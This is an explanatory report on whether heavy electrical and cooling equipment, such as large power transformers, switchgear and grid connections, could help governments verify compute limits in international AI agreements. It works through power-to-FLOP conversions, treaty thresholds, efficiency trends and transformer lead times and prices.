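# Can Transformers, Turbines, Cooling Equipment and Grid Connections Help Verify AI Agreements?

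## Why would verifiers look beyond AI chips?

In an international AI agreement, governments commit to limit how they, and the companies on their territory, build or use advanced AI systems. Several published proposals would cap the computation used to train a single model, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer). Governments that accept such a cap also need a way to check each other's compliance, which arms-control specialists call verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations.

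Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to limit their own AI work if they cannot trust rivals to do the same, since one-sided restraint could put them at a strategic disadvantage. Checking matters because a signature or a company's own statement does little to reassure a government with that worry.

AI models are hard to verify by inspecting the models themselves. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), the weights of the top open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves copies on many machines, and Barnett considers proving that no copies remain an unsolved problem. Nobody can copy a building full of processors in the same way. Proposals therefore rely on verification hooks, which are physical items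 or records that an outsider can use to check whether a party is keeping an agreement.

AI chips are currently the main target for verification. Only a handful of firms make the most advanced chips and the memory and machinery behind them, and a large training run needs a great many chips. Barnett puts the requirement for training a frontier model at 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs (the processors that do most AI work), while a single cluster of only a few GPUs can run the finished model. Training is therefore the stage with a large physical footprint, and most caps address it. Many of the chips are also concentrated in large sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* counts about 2.5 million H100-equivalents in 13 large US data centers, out of roughly 15 million delivered to customers worldwide by late 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip,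 a unit that allows comparison between sites with newer and older processors.

### Three verification tasks

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that any capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under some form of control. It derives three tasks for verifiers from this principle.

The verifiers' first task is to keep monitored chips within the rules. Inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic can show what a known data center is doing. If doubt remains, the operator can cut power to the whole site while others watch. Koopmanschap and Barten think these measures are enough, at least technically.

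Verifiers would also have to monitor new chips, following each one from the factory through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored building. In the worst case, governments could halt production altogether, because so few plants make frontier chips.

Finally, verifiers have to find hidden chips. Owners would declare most existing chips for monitoring when an agreement begins, and verifiers would search for the ones left out. An undeclared facility is a data center that its operator must report under an agreement but has not. If verifiers catch every new chip, they need to search only once, at the start, because hidden sites can no longer grow.

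Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other two tasks do. They cite data that link 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier chips to an owning company. The data come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Epoch attributes another 1.12 million chips to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. After further tracing, Koopmanschap and Barten would still expect about a million chips to have no known owner. Even when the owner is known, sales records may not show which building holds the chip.

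Searching for buildings works well only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100-equivalents with about 10 megawatts (MW) of power demand. One classifier of satellite images found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter shipping container with no noticeable external cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10 MW detection limit rests on a single open study, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also say that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if their owners actively conceal them.

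Data-center equipment other than chips is mostly useful for finding undeclared chips. A state that keeps a cluster of chips off every register must still power and cool them, so a purchase of heavy electrical equipment could point to a building missing from chip records. Such equipment also offers a rough cross-check on new chips, because verifiers would have reason to question a site with far more electrical capacity than its declared computing can explain. It adds little to the monitoring of known sites, where inspectors can look at the chips themselves.

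### How chip tracking could weaken

AI chips could spread to so many makers, owners and places that tracking them would no longer cover all significant computing. People who worry about this chip diffusion disagree over how close it is.

New chip makers could make AI chips harder to track. Barnett says that tracking new production is tractable because few factories are involved, and that it would become much harder if the supply chain spread out. More speculatively, he suggests that a new manufacturing method might not need today's enormous plants, though he does not expect one soon because new semiconductor processes have historically taken decades to mature. Koopmanschap and Barten also think the supply chain is unlikely to disperse in the coming years, and that a covert factory cannot produce frontier chips today. They expect covert production to become easier if a violation comes to require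 fewer or simpler chips, but argue that even then a secret factory would be easier to find than the data centers it supplied.

The number of untracked chips could also grow even if the same few companies keep making them. Smuggled chips may leave no formal record. Some states may refuse to take part, others may stockpile chips before a ban, and armed forces may keep theirs out of any count. Barnett accepts that relatively few large data centers hold most AI computing, but he worries about absolute numbers. Verifiers could track a very large share of the world's chips and still miss enough for one big training run. He considers this problem harder than tracking new production and perhaps impossible to reverse.

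It is disputed how useful a partial chip register would be. A violator might stay under any limit on cluster size through *distributed training*, which splits one run across separate sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that such a run is less efficient than a centralized one and so needs more chips in total, which makes a register covering a large fraction of chips hard to evade. But it acknowledges that newer methods can combine different kinds of chip, so a violator could supplement registered chips with older, unregistered ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) assumes that verifiers have already located the vast majority of chips and leaves open whether they can. Its proposal to screen models' prompts and responses would need almost complete coverage, since running a model takes relatively few chips.

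Finally, chip tracking could weaken regardless of where chips go, because better training methods reduce the computing that a given capability requires. Barnett cites estimates of that reduction from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At the low end, Scher and Thiergart calculate, a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would take only about 1,000 two years later. At the high end, 10,000 chips would shrink to fewer than 200 in one year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this trend as the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through computing. It adds that developers can also fine-tune, or further train, an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the original computing.

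However, better methods help everyone who has access to them, so the actors with the most chips may continue to have the most capable systems. Scher and Thiergart call this the performance effect. Watching the largest users may therefore be enough if the agreement is meant to control the strongest systems at any given time. But if it is meant to keep everyone below some fixed level of danger, the number of actors who can cross that level keeps growing, whatever the leaders do.

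Power equipment would help with only some of these problems. A transformer carries the same load whether the chips behind it came from a familiar firm, a new one or a smuggler, so it could still be useful to verifiers if chip makers multiply or untracked stocks grow. It would not help if computing needs fall, because a smaller run also draws less power. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, similar to some 5,500 American homes, and consider that too small to reveal a secret site. In their example, a violator spreads 100,000 chips over 20 such clusters and pays perhaps 30 percent more for the run, which a determined state could afford.

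Commercial developers have less reason to scatter their chips than a state breaking a ban, which would choose its layout for secrecy. The best guess in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* (2025) was that companies would keep training at single sites for another two years, because those sites were growing fast enough, but that forecast concerns firms with nothing to hide.

### The path of power and heat

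A data center turns electricity into computation and heat, and almost all of its large equipment either supports the computation or handles the heat. The electricity comes from the public grid, from generators at the site (*on-site generation*, or behind-the-meter power), or from both. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, for example, was to start on its own natural-gas plant and connect to the grid as it grew.

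According to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a traditional data center using a few megawatts can connect to the local distribution network, at voltages such as 13.2 or 34.5 kilovolts. Sites that need more than 100 MW should connect to the high-voltage transmission grid. IFP, an American think tank, compares 100 MW to the demand of roughly 75,000 homes.

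Transmission voltage is far too high for anything inside the building, so a large power transformer steps it down. These transformers are usually rated at 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA) or more. MVA measures the load a transformer can carry, which is slightly more than the usable megawatts (MW), because some of the current in an alternating-current system does no useful work. The ratio of MW to MVA is called the power factor, and Mohammadi and colleagues give 0.92 to 0.95 as typical where a data center meets the grid. At those values, a fully loaded 100 MVA transformer delivers 92 to 95 MW.

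Switchgear comes next. It consists of the breakers, switches and fuses that route power around the site and isolate faults. According to *EasyRider* (2026), an on-site substation in a very large data center usually feeds medium- and low-voltage switchgear, then the backup supply, then the distribution units that serve the rows of computers. *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (2026) defines medium voltage as anything above 1,000 volts of alternating current. Smaller transformers reduce it, typically to 480 volts, for indoor use.

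When the grid fails, backup batteries in an uninterruptible power supply take over immediately, and diesel generators start within seconds. Epoch AI mentions that plans for one data center in Anthropic's Project Rainier include 238 emergency diesel generators.

Power then reaches the racks, the cabinets that hold the computers. Racks in ordinary data centers commonly use about 10 kilowatts, while Nvidia's NVL72 rack, which holds 72 GPUs, uses more than 100. Air removes heat too poorly to cool a rack like that, so in modern AI data centers a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to a separate loop of water. The water carries the heat to a chiller, which is a refrigeration machine. A water-cooled chiller sends the heat on to a cooling tower, where evaporation removes it, while an air-cooled chiller blows outside air over its own coils. Cooling towers and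 air-cooled chillers have to stand in the open air, so they show up in satellite images.

Only part of the power that enters the site reaches the computers. Epoch AI treats the load as nested layers, from the GPUs to the servers around them, then all the computing equipment, and finally the whole facility with its cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's total power divided by the power that reaches the computers. With a PUE of 1.25, a site drawing 100 MW has 80 MW for computing.

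A verifier who knows the maximum rating of any stage along this path also knows an upper limit on the capacity beyond that stage. The verifier can't tell from the rating how much of that capacity the owner uses, or for what.

### Five tests of a good hook

Five questions decide whether a piece of equipment could serve as a verification hook:

- Need: can any data center do without it?
- Concentration: do few suppliers make it?
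- Traceability: can a verifier follow a unit from the factory to its user?
- Specificity: can a verifier tell AI use from other uses?
- Durability: will the answers to the other four questions hold for as long as an agreement does?

Chips do well on the first four for now, and the worry about chip diffusion is in effect a worry about the fifth. Power and cooling equipment differs from chips. Every data center needs some way to bring in electricity and get rid of heat, but it may not need a particular type of equipment. A site with its own turbines can do without a grid connection, at least for a while, so the need test applies to each type separately.

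Scher and Thiergart's strongest objection to tracking data centers is that many of them have little to do with AI. Their appendix "Track AI Chips, Not Data Centers" cites a 2024 estimate that more than 80 percent of data-center power went to work other than AI. A rule that covered every medium or large data center would include hundreds or thousands of irrelevant sites, some of them running classified government networks that no state would open to foreigners. Inspectors who did get in would look for AI chips anyway. The AI share has probably risen since, but the objection also applies to electrical equipment, because factories and utilities buy transformers and switchgear too. Scher and Thiergart still conclude that agreements would benefit from monitoring both chips and data-center construction, with chips as the more reliable of the two. That is a reasonable position, and any case for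 monitoring electrical equipment has to start from it.

A register built around today's low-voltage equipment could also become outdated quickly, because that equipment is changing. *EasyRider* describes a move toward racks or rows that run on direct current at up to 800 volts and draw as much as one megawatt each. Equipment at the grid end seems likely to change less, because very large sites will still receive power at high voltage.

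Much of this equipment is now scarce, which makes the concentration test easy to misread. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) treats the supply of electrical equipment as a vulnerability for AI growth through 2030. A chokepoint is a stage of supply that buyers cannot avoid and few suppliers control. A shortage means only that orders exceed output, which can happen in an industry with fifty makers as easily as in one with three. A long *lead time*, the wait from order to delivery, can therefore make a product look like a chokepoint even when many companies make it.

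RMI's *Solving the Gridlock* attributes the shortage of grid equipment to combined demand from sources including data centers, new factories, electric transport and heating, and the replacement of old infrastructure. This demand is unrelated to how many firms make the equipment. The shortage could end if demand eased, factories expanded or high prices attracted new producers. It helps a verifier while it lasts, because a buyer who must wait for a transformer has few ways to get one quietly. After it ends, the important factor is how many sellers' records the verifier would have to examine.

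## How much computing does a given amount of power equipment allow?

A verifier can convert the rating of a site's main transformer into a ceiling on FLOP in four steps. Suppose a 100 MVA transformer feeds a data center full of H100s, which date from 2022.

1. Multiply the transformer's rating by the power factor to get the usable power. At a power factor of 0.95, 100 MVA gives 95 MW.
2. Divide by the PUE to get the power that reaches the computers. At a PUE of 1.25, that is 76 MW.
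3. Divide by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the server and network around it. At 1.3 kilowatts per H100, 76 MW runs about 58,000 chips.
4. Multiply the number of chips by the speed of each one, by the utilization and by the length of the run in seconds. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Utilization is the share of that top speed that the chips average over a run, here 35 percent. Over 90 days the site can perform about 1.6×10²⁶ FLOP.

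In one line:

FLOP = MVA × power factor ÷ PUE ÷ megawatts per chip × FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* puts a recent frontier training run at roughly 10²⁶ FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), so one transformer at the bottom of the large-power class could power such a run over about two months. The biggest runs use more. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train. A run of that size would need three of these transformers for 90 days.

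### Which assumptions matter most

The worked example's electrical assumptions are fairly safe. It allows 1.6 kilowatts per H100 (1.3 kilowatts times a PUE of 1.25), about 5 percent less than an estimate based on Epoch AI's multipliers. Epoch AI multiplies a GPU's rated power by 1.53 for the rest of the server, 1.14 for network switches and other computing equipment, and 1.4 for cooling and losses at peak load, or 2.44 in all. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so it would need about 1.7 kilowatts from the site's supply. The multipliers come largely from the specifications of a newer Nvidia system, and real sites vary. With cooling and losses, 10,000 H100s need about 16 MW, more than Koopmanschap and Barten's round figure of 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents, which allows only 1 kilowatt per chip.

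The choice of PUE makes a modest difference. Epoch AI's 1.4 averages one source's 1.44 for data centers over 30 MW and another's 1.35 for AI sites with Nvidia chips. Both figures are for peak load, which the transformer has to carry. At 1.4, the transformer in the example would supply about 52,000 chips instead of 58,000. A verifier who wants an upper limit should assume an efficient site, but even a perfect PUE of 1 would raise the 58,000 by only a quarter.

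Utilization and arithmetic precision have much larger effects. AI chips can work with numbers stored in 16 bits, 8 bits or fewer, and shorter numbers are less exact but faster to process. As a rough rule, halving the length doubles the speed (Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI chips*). The worked example uses the 16-bit speed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, assumes 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilization when estimating the cost of training runs. On those assumptions, the same 58,000 H100s would perform about 4.5×10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, nearly three times as many as in the worked example.

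The same transformer supports more computing with newer chips. NVIDIA says that a 100 MW site can hold 40,000 of its Rubin GPUs, which are now in full production. That is 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, apparently including cooling and other overhead, so the transformer's 95 MW can supply 38,000 GPUs without a separate PUE adjustment. (If the 100 MW covered only the computers, the number of GPUs would be a fifth lower.) Each GPU performs 4×10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 35 percent utilization, the site would perform about 4.1×10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, 2.6 times the H100 result.

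In the shorter number format that NVIDIA labels FP8/FP6, each Rubin GPU performs 17.5×10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and the site's total rises to about 1.8×10²⁷ FLOP. These are NVIDIA's figures for a large site built to its own design, and an operator may not achieve them. Still, the same 100 MVA transformer allows 1.6×10²⁶ FLOP under one reasonable set of assumptions and eleven times as much under another. A verifier who doesn't know which chips a site uses should assume the best ones on the market.

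An agreement that limits FLOP also has to state which number format it means. US export controls avoid most of this problem by using total processing performance, which Koopmanschap and Barten mention as an alternative. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the format, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one.

### Treaty limits in megawatts

Koopmanschap and Barten compile the limits in four published proposals. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Al Ramiah and colleagues would set the ban at 10²⁵. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would both set it at 10²⁷ and require licensing from 10²⁵.

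The strictest limit, proposed by Scher and colleagues, is low by today's standards. They estimate that training took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5×10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so their ban would prevent a developer from repeating either run. They argue that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities, and that setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

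Solving the formula for power gives the power requirement for each limit. The H100 columns use the assumptions of the worked example, and the Rubin columns use NVIDIA's site figures with the same 35 percent utilization.

| Training limit (FLOP) | H100s, 90 days | H100s, one year | Rubin, 16-bit, 90 days | Rubin, FP8/FP6, 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 0.6 MW | 0.15 MW | 0.23 MW | 0.05 MW |
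| 10²⁵ | 6 MW | 1.5 MW | 2.3 MW | 0.5 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 60 MW | 15 MW | 23 MW | 5 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 600 MW | 150 MW | 230 MW | 52 MW |

Heavy electrical equipment could help police a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. A violator using H100s would need six or seven 100 MVA transformers to finish a run that size in 90 days, and one using Rubin GPUs would still need tens or hundreds of megawatts. These figures assume a single site, but a violator could split the run across several.

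A limit of 10²⁶ is borderline. Reaching it takes 60 MW of H100s, which is less than one large power transformer can supply, and perhaps as little as 5 MW of the newest chips. Reaching 10²⁵ takes 6 MW at most. The local distribution network can often supply that much, and satellite images reliably reveal data centers only above about 10 MW.

Below that, there are too many possible hiding places to manage. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Those figures include only known data centers, and millions of ordinary commercial customers also have loads of around 0.1 MW. Someone could hide a run of 10²⁴ FLOP among them, especially if it lasted a year.

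Electrical equipment cannot help verify the lowest limits. Four H100s can reach 10²² FLOP in 90 days. Scher and colleagues would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility, and 16 H100s draw about 26 kilowatts, roughly as much as two dozen American homes. Verifiers would have to find such small clusters through the chips themselves or people who know about the clusters.

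### Slower runs and limits on speed

A computing run needs less power if it takes longer. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s takes 60 MW for 90 days, 30 MW for 180 days, 15 MW for a year or about 7.5 MW for two years. The total electricity is the same in each case, but a violator willing to wait needs much smaller power equipment.

Slow training is a serious drawback for a company that wants to lead the field. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a model that takes two years to train would be far behind its rivals when finished. The delay matters less to a state seeking a particular capability that all parties have agreed not to pursue, because if the others comply, they won't get ahead in the meantime.

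Some proposals deal with this by limiting the speed of a cluster as well as the size of a run. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* would ban clusters at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and *Keep the Future Human* at 10²⁰. In 16-bit arithmetic, these speeds correspond to 10,000 H100s drawing about 16 MW and 100,000 drawing about 160 MW. At 35 percent utilization, a 10²⁷ FLOP run would take nine years at the lower speed and eleven months at the higher one, so the higher limit provides much less protection against slow runs.

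Electrical equipment is also better suited to verifying speed limits than limits on total FLOP, because the verifier can compare a site's transformers with the speed limit without guessing how long the chips will run or how busy they are. The power that corresponds to a speed limit still depends on the chip. With Rubin GPUs in 16-bit arithmetic, the two bans correspond to about 6 MW and 63 MW. Licensing starts at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in one proposal and 10¹⁸ in the other, and even with H100s those speeds need only 0.16 MW and 1.6 MW.

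### How rising efficiency moves the result

Chips do more computing per watt every year, so a fixed FLOP limit takes less and less power to reach. Scher and Thiergart cite an Epoch AI estimate that computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, 10 MW in four years would do as much computing as about 65 MW does now.

Newer estimates of the general trend are mostly lower. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) implies that 10 MW would support as much computing after four years as 38 MW did at the start. Epoch AI repeated the 40 percent figure in 2026 but also gave a doubling time of 2.7 years, which implies only 29 percent a year. At that rate, 10 MW would match 28 MW.

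*To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a study of the cost of keeping AI-generated content, has figures for individual chips that help explain the spread. Energy per trillion 16-bit operations fell elevenfold in four years, from 14.14 joules on Nvidia's P100 in 2016 to 1.28 on the A100 in 2020. It fell less than threefold over the next four years, to 0.44 on the B200 in 2024. The study's average for the whole period is a 31 percent fall in energy each year, equivalent to 45 percent more computing per watt each year. The comparison of H100s with Rubin GPUs also suggests slower recent progress in 16-bit arithmetic, with a gain of 2.6 times in about four years, or 27 percent a year.

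The trend is steeper if every chip runs in its shortest number format. *To Store or To Regenerate?* finds that energy per operation falls by 42 percent a year in that case. At that rate, 10 MW would do as much computing in four years as nearly 90 MW does now. Epoch AI says that common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4 and have little or no room to shrink further, so this source of gains may be running out. For 16-bit arithmetic, computing per watt seems more likely to grow by a factor of roughly 3 to 4.5 over the next four years than by 6.6.

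Training methods, which determine the FLOP needed for a given capability, have been improving even faster than chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, collects three estimates, all near the low end of the range that Barnett cites:

- Epoch AI found that the computing needed to reach a set level of performance halves about every eight months, or falls nearly threefold a year.
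- Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the gain was about fourfold a year.
- Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimated about threefold a year.

The three numbers are close, but they don't all measure the same thing. Gundlach and colleagues inferred theirs from the prices of open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, and Amodei offered his as a guess. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the neural-network design behind most language models (unrelated to the electrical kind), cut the computing required by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar jump could happen again with little warning.

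If chips become 40 percent more energy-efficient each year and training methods become three times as efficient, the two gains multiply, and the power needed to train a model of given ability falls by a factor of 4.2 each year. A model that takes 60 MW for 90 days to train today would need about 14 MW after one year and 3.4 MW after two. One that takes 600 MW today would need about 8 MW after three years. By then, both training runs would use too little power for heavy equipment to reveal them.

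Scher and colleagues conclude that limits on computing must be accompanied by restrictions on research into better training methods. If such restrictions worked, only the chip trend would remain, and electrical equipment would stay useful for several more years. Whether governments could enforce them is much less certain. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, and argue that the task is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

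Ostrovsky reports that the power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that electricity demand from data centers rose 17 percent that year, even though power use per AI task is falling rapidly. Epoch AI finds that the watts consumed per dollar spent on AI chips have stayed roughly flat. A billion dollars' worth of chips therefore uses about as much power as it did several years ago, though it provides far more computing. This makes power equipment a better guide to who is spending heavily on AI than to who has passed a particular level of ability.

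### What a power ceiling leaves open

An upper limit on a site's computing is more useful for showing that the site could not have broken an agreement than for showing that it did. A site with 5 MW of H100s would need about three years to complete a 10²⁶-operation run. With Rubin GPUs, it would need about 14 months in 16-bit arithmetic and about three months in FP8/FP6. A verifier could therefore rule out a quick violation only after establishing that the site lacked the newest chips.

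A high rating is much weaker evidence, because the site may not contain AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the US Energy Information Administration's count of 137 American cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 MW. A 500 MW site filled with H100s could perform over 8×10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, but the specialized processors that mine bitcoin cannot train a language model. An inspector could not tell from the transformers which kind of chip the site held. Operators also install spare transformers to keep the site running if one fails, so the combined ratings can exceed the most power the building ever draws.

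Sites that do hold AI chips spend much of their time on work other than final training runs. Ostrovsky reports that the final training run accounts for less than a quarter of research and development computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest goes to experiments and unreleased models. The same types of chip are also used for inference, which means answering users' requests. A transformer running near its limit could be supporting any mixture of these activities.

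FLOP is a poor measure of inference capacity because the number of users or AI agents a site can serve also depends on the chips' memory and on how quickly they exchange data. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarizes a finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. NVIDIA claims that its Rubin racks produce up to ten times as much text per megawatt as the previous generation, for one model under particular settings. If an agreement limited how widely a company could deploy a model, rather than how it trained one, the power-to-FLOP formula would be a poor guide to how many users or agents a site could serve. Verifiers would need to estimate that number per megawatt separately and revise the estimate for every new generation of chips.

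## Can large transformers and switchgear be traced to data centers?

A verifier can use a transformer's rating to put an upper limit on a site's computing only if they know which transformer feeds the site. Large transformers are easy to trace at first, because factories build them one at a time for particular orders. But the trail often ends at a utility, which may use one transformer to serve a data center, a town and several factories at once.

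### How factories make a large power transformer

A transformer is mainly a steel core with coils of copper wire around it. Alternating current in one coil magnetizes the core back and forth, and the changing magnetism produces a voltage in the other coil. The ratio of turns in the coils sets the ratio of the voltages. In a simple design, a unit that takes in 230 kilovolts and delivers 34.5 kilovolts has 20 turns on the first coil for every 3 on the second.

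The largest transformers weigh up to 450 metric tons, according to S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026), an interview with the head of Hitachi Energy, the world's biggest transformer maker. *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026), a Johns Hopkins University study, estimates that transformers contain about 1,030 tons of steel and 66 tons of copper per gigavolt-ampere (GVA, or 1,000 MVA). At that average, a 100 MVA transformer contains about 100 tons of steel and 7 tons of copper.

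Factories rarely keep large units in stock, because each buyer specifies the voltages, cooling and dimensions that suit a particular site on the grid. The trade publication Utility Dive cites an industry estimate of more than 80,000 transformer types in the US power system. In 2023 the GAO, the US government's audit office, reported that this lack of standard designs would make a federal stockpile difficult.

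Several steps limit how fast a plant can build large transformers. The core needs grain-oriented electrical steel, whose crystals mills align so that it magnetizes with little energy loss. Skilled workers wind the coils by hand. Factories must also test and certify each large transformer individually, which is one reason they cannot mass-produce them, according to CWIEME Berlin, a trade fair for electrical manufacturers. A plant can therefore ship transformers no faster than its test bays can test them.

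Adding manufacturing capacity is also slow. Specialized factory machines can take two to four years to arrive, and engineers need time to learn the custom designs, according to pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026). Daemers (2026) writes in *Europe's Power Grid Challenge* that building new capacity takes three to four years and that major makers have full order books until the end of the decade.

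### Lead times and prices

Most published averages come from Wood Mackenzie, a consulting firm that surveys orders. The table combines figures from its *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* and *Making the connection* (2025) with three others. The 2010 figure comes from ReliaMag's *The Aging Transformer Fleet*, which attributes it to data from a US trade case. Hitachi Energy's chief executive gave the figure for his own company, and the latest figure comes from Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (2026).

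| Date | Equipment | Lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Large power transformers, US | 5 to 16 months | ReliaMag |
| 2021 | Transformers, average | About 50 weeks | Wood Mackenzie |
| 2024 | Transformers, average | 120 weeks | Wood Mackenzie |
| Early 2025 | Power transformers, average | 138 weeks | Wood Mackenzie |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Power transformers, average | 128 weeks | Wood Mackenzie |
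| Second quarter of 2025 | Generator step-up transformers, average | 143 weeks | Wood Mackenzie |
| January 2026 | Hitachi Energy's large units | Up to 40 months | S&P Global |
| May 2026 | Largest power transformers | More than 24 months | Rystad Energy |

A generator step-up transformer raises the voltage at a power plant. Press accounts of the 2025 survey usually give 144 weeks for step-up units.

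Newer averages are scarce. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines*, from July 2026, still gives 128 weeks, and three to five years for the biggest units. In November, Energy News Beat's *It Can Take Three Years to Replace a Giant Grid Transformer* reported that large units are commonly quoted at 36 months, though it is a newsletter and a weaker source. The same month, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026) reported waits of more than two years, citing the Johns Hopkins study. The evidence suggests that a typical large order takes roughly two to three years, and that the biggest or most specialized units take longer.

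Waits this long could give a verifier early warning. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) estimates that a data center building takes roughly two years to construct. A developer who needs a large transformer on opening day may have to order it before construction begins, when satellite images would not yet show any building work.

Transformer prices have also risen, but not enough to deter a violator. Power transformers cost 77 percent more in 2025 than in 2019, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*. Recent European contracts for units of 50 to 100 MVA came to $30,000 to $35,000 per MVA, according to Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing*, which summarizes Rystad Energy's research. At that rate, a 100 MVA unit would cost $3 million to $3.5 million, although US utilities told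 the GAO of prices as high as $10 million. Even the higher price is tiny compared with the cost of the tens of thousands of AI chips that such a unit can power. Many buyers already accept higher prices to avoid delay, according to Christoffersen's *Transformer procurement strategies evolve to mitigate growing sourcing risks*.

### How real is the shortage?

Yao and Dvorkin modeled whether US supply can keep up until 2030. Their study covers transformers along with the inverters, converters and backup supplies that connect generators and large loads to the grid. The model works in four steps:

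1. It projects growth in generation and demand and converts it into equipment. Each gigawatt of new generation calls for 1.1 GVA of step-up transformers, 2.25 GVA of transmission transformers and 2.32 GVA of distribution transformers.
2. It adds replacements for old units. The share of transformers that have failed by age t is 1 − exp(−(t/α)^β). In the optimistic case α is about 50 years and β is 4.6, so 63 percent have failed by age 50. In the pessimistic case, the same share has failed by age 41.
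3. It converts the equipment into tons of copper, steel and other materials, and compares them with the amounts that trade and production data suggest will reach these manufacturers.
4. When materials run short, it first tries to supply all types of equipment in proportion. It then gives priority to grid transformers, followed by equipment for generators and finally equipment for loads such as data centers.

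Copper is the first material to run short, in 2027. In the high-growth scenario, the supply of grid transformers meets demand through 2029 but falls 107 GVA, or 14.5 percent, short of the requirement in 2030. That gap widens to 25 percent if trade disruption cuts material supplies from less predictable regions by 70 percent. In the baseline scenario, the 2030 shortfall is 120 GVA, all of it in equipment other than grid transformers, and includes 40 percent of the transformers that data centers need on their own sites.

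That last figure depends heavily on the fourth step, which puts data centers last in the queue. Dvorkin told Trapnell that, in practice, utilities have to outbid well-funded data-center developers. The model also omits prices, inventories, recycling, refurbishment and the output limits of individual factories. Yao and Dvorkin present their numbers as indicators for particular scenarios, not as forecasts.

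Wood Mackenzie, by contrast, expects the US shortage of power transformers to shrink from an estimated 7,400 units in 2025 to 1,100 in 2030, as factories expand and cuts to federal support slow renewable projects. Its forecast concentrates on orders and factories, while the other concentrates on materials. Neither justifies assuming that the shortage will last as long as a treaty.

Some sellers deny that there is a shortage. Patrick Tarver, who owns the broker Bolt Electrical, told Power Magazine that he could deliver a standard substation transformer in any voltage class 12 to 14 months after the buyer approves the engineering drawings. He adds 12 to 15 percent to the factory price and claims he still undercuts the largest manufacturers. He says utilities wait for years because their approved-supplier lists and internal hierarchies keep other sellers from reaching the people who could buy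 from them.

Other evidence partly supports Tarver. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* reports that suppliers' margins on power transformers have increased fourfold, which fits his claim that makers exploit the panic. Power Peak Digest reports that Turkey, China, South Korea and India have spare manufacturing capacity, and that one Chinese maker has delivered very high-voltage units to the US in a year. Some buyers also book capacity with several suppliers at once, so order books may exaggerate demand.

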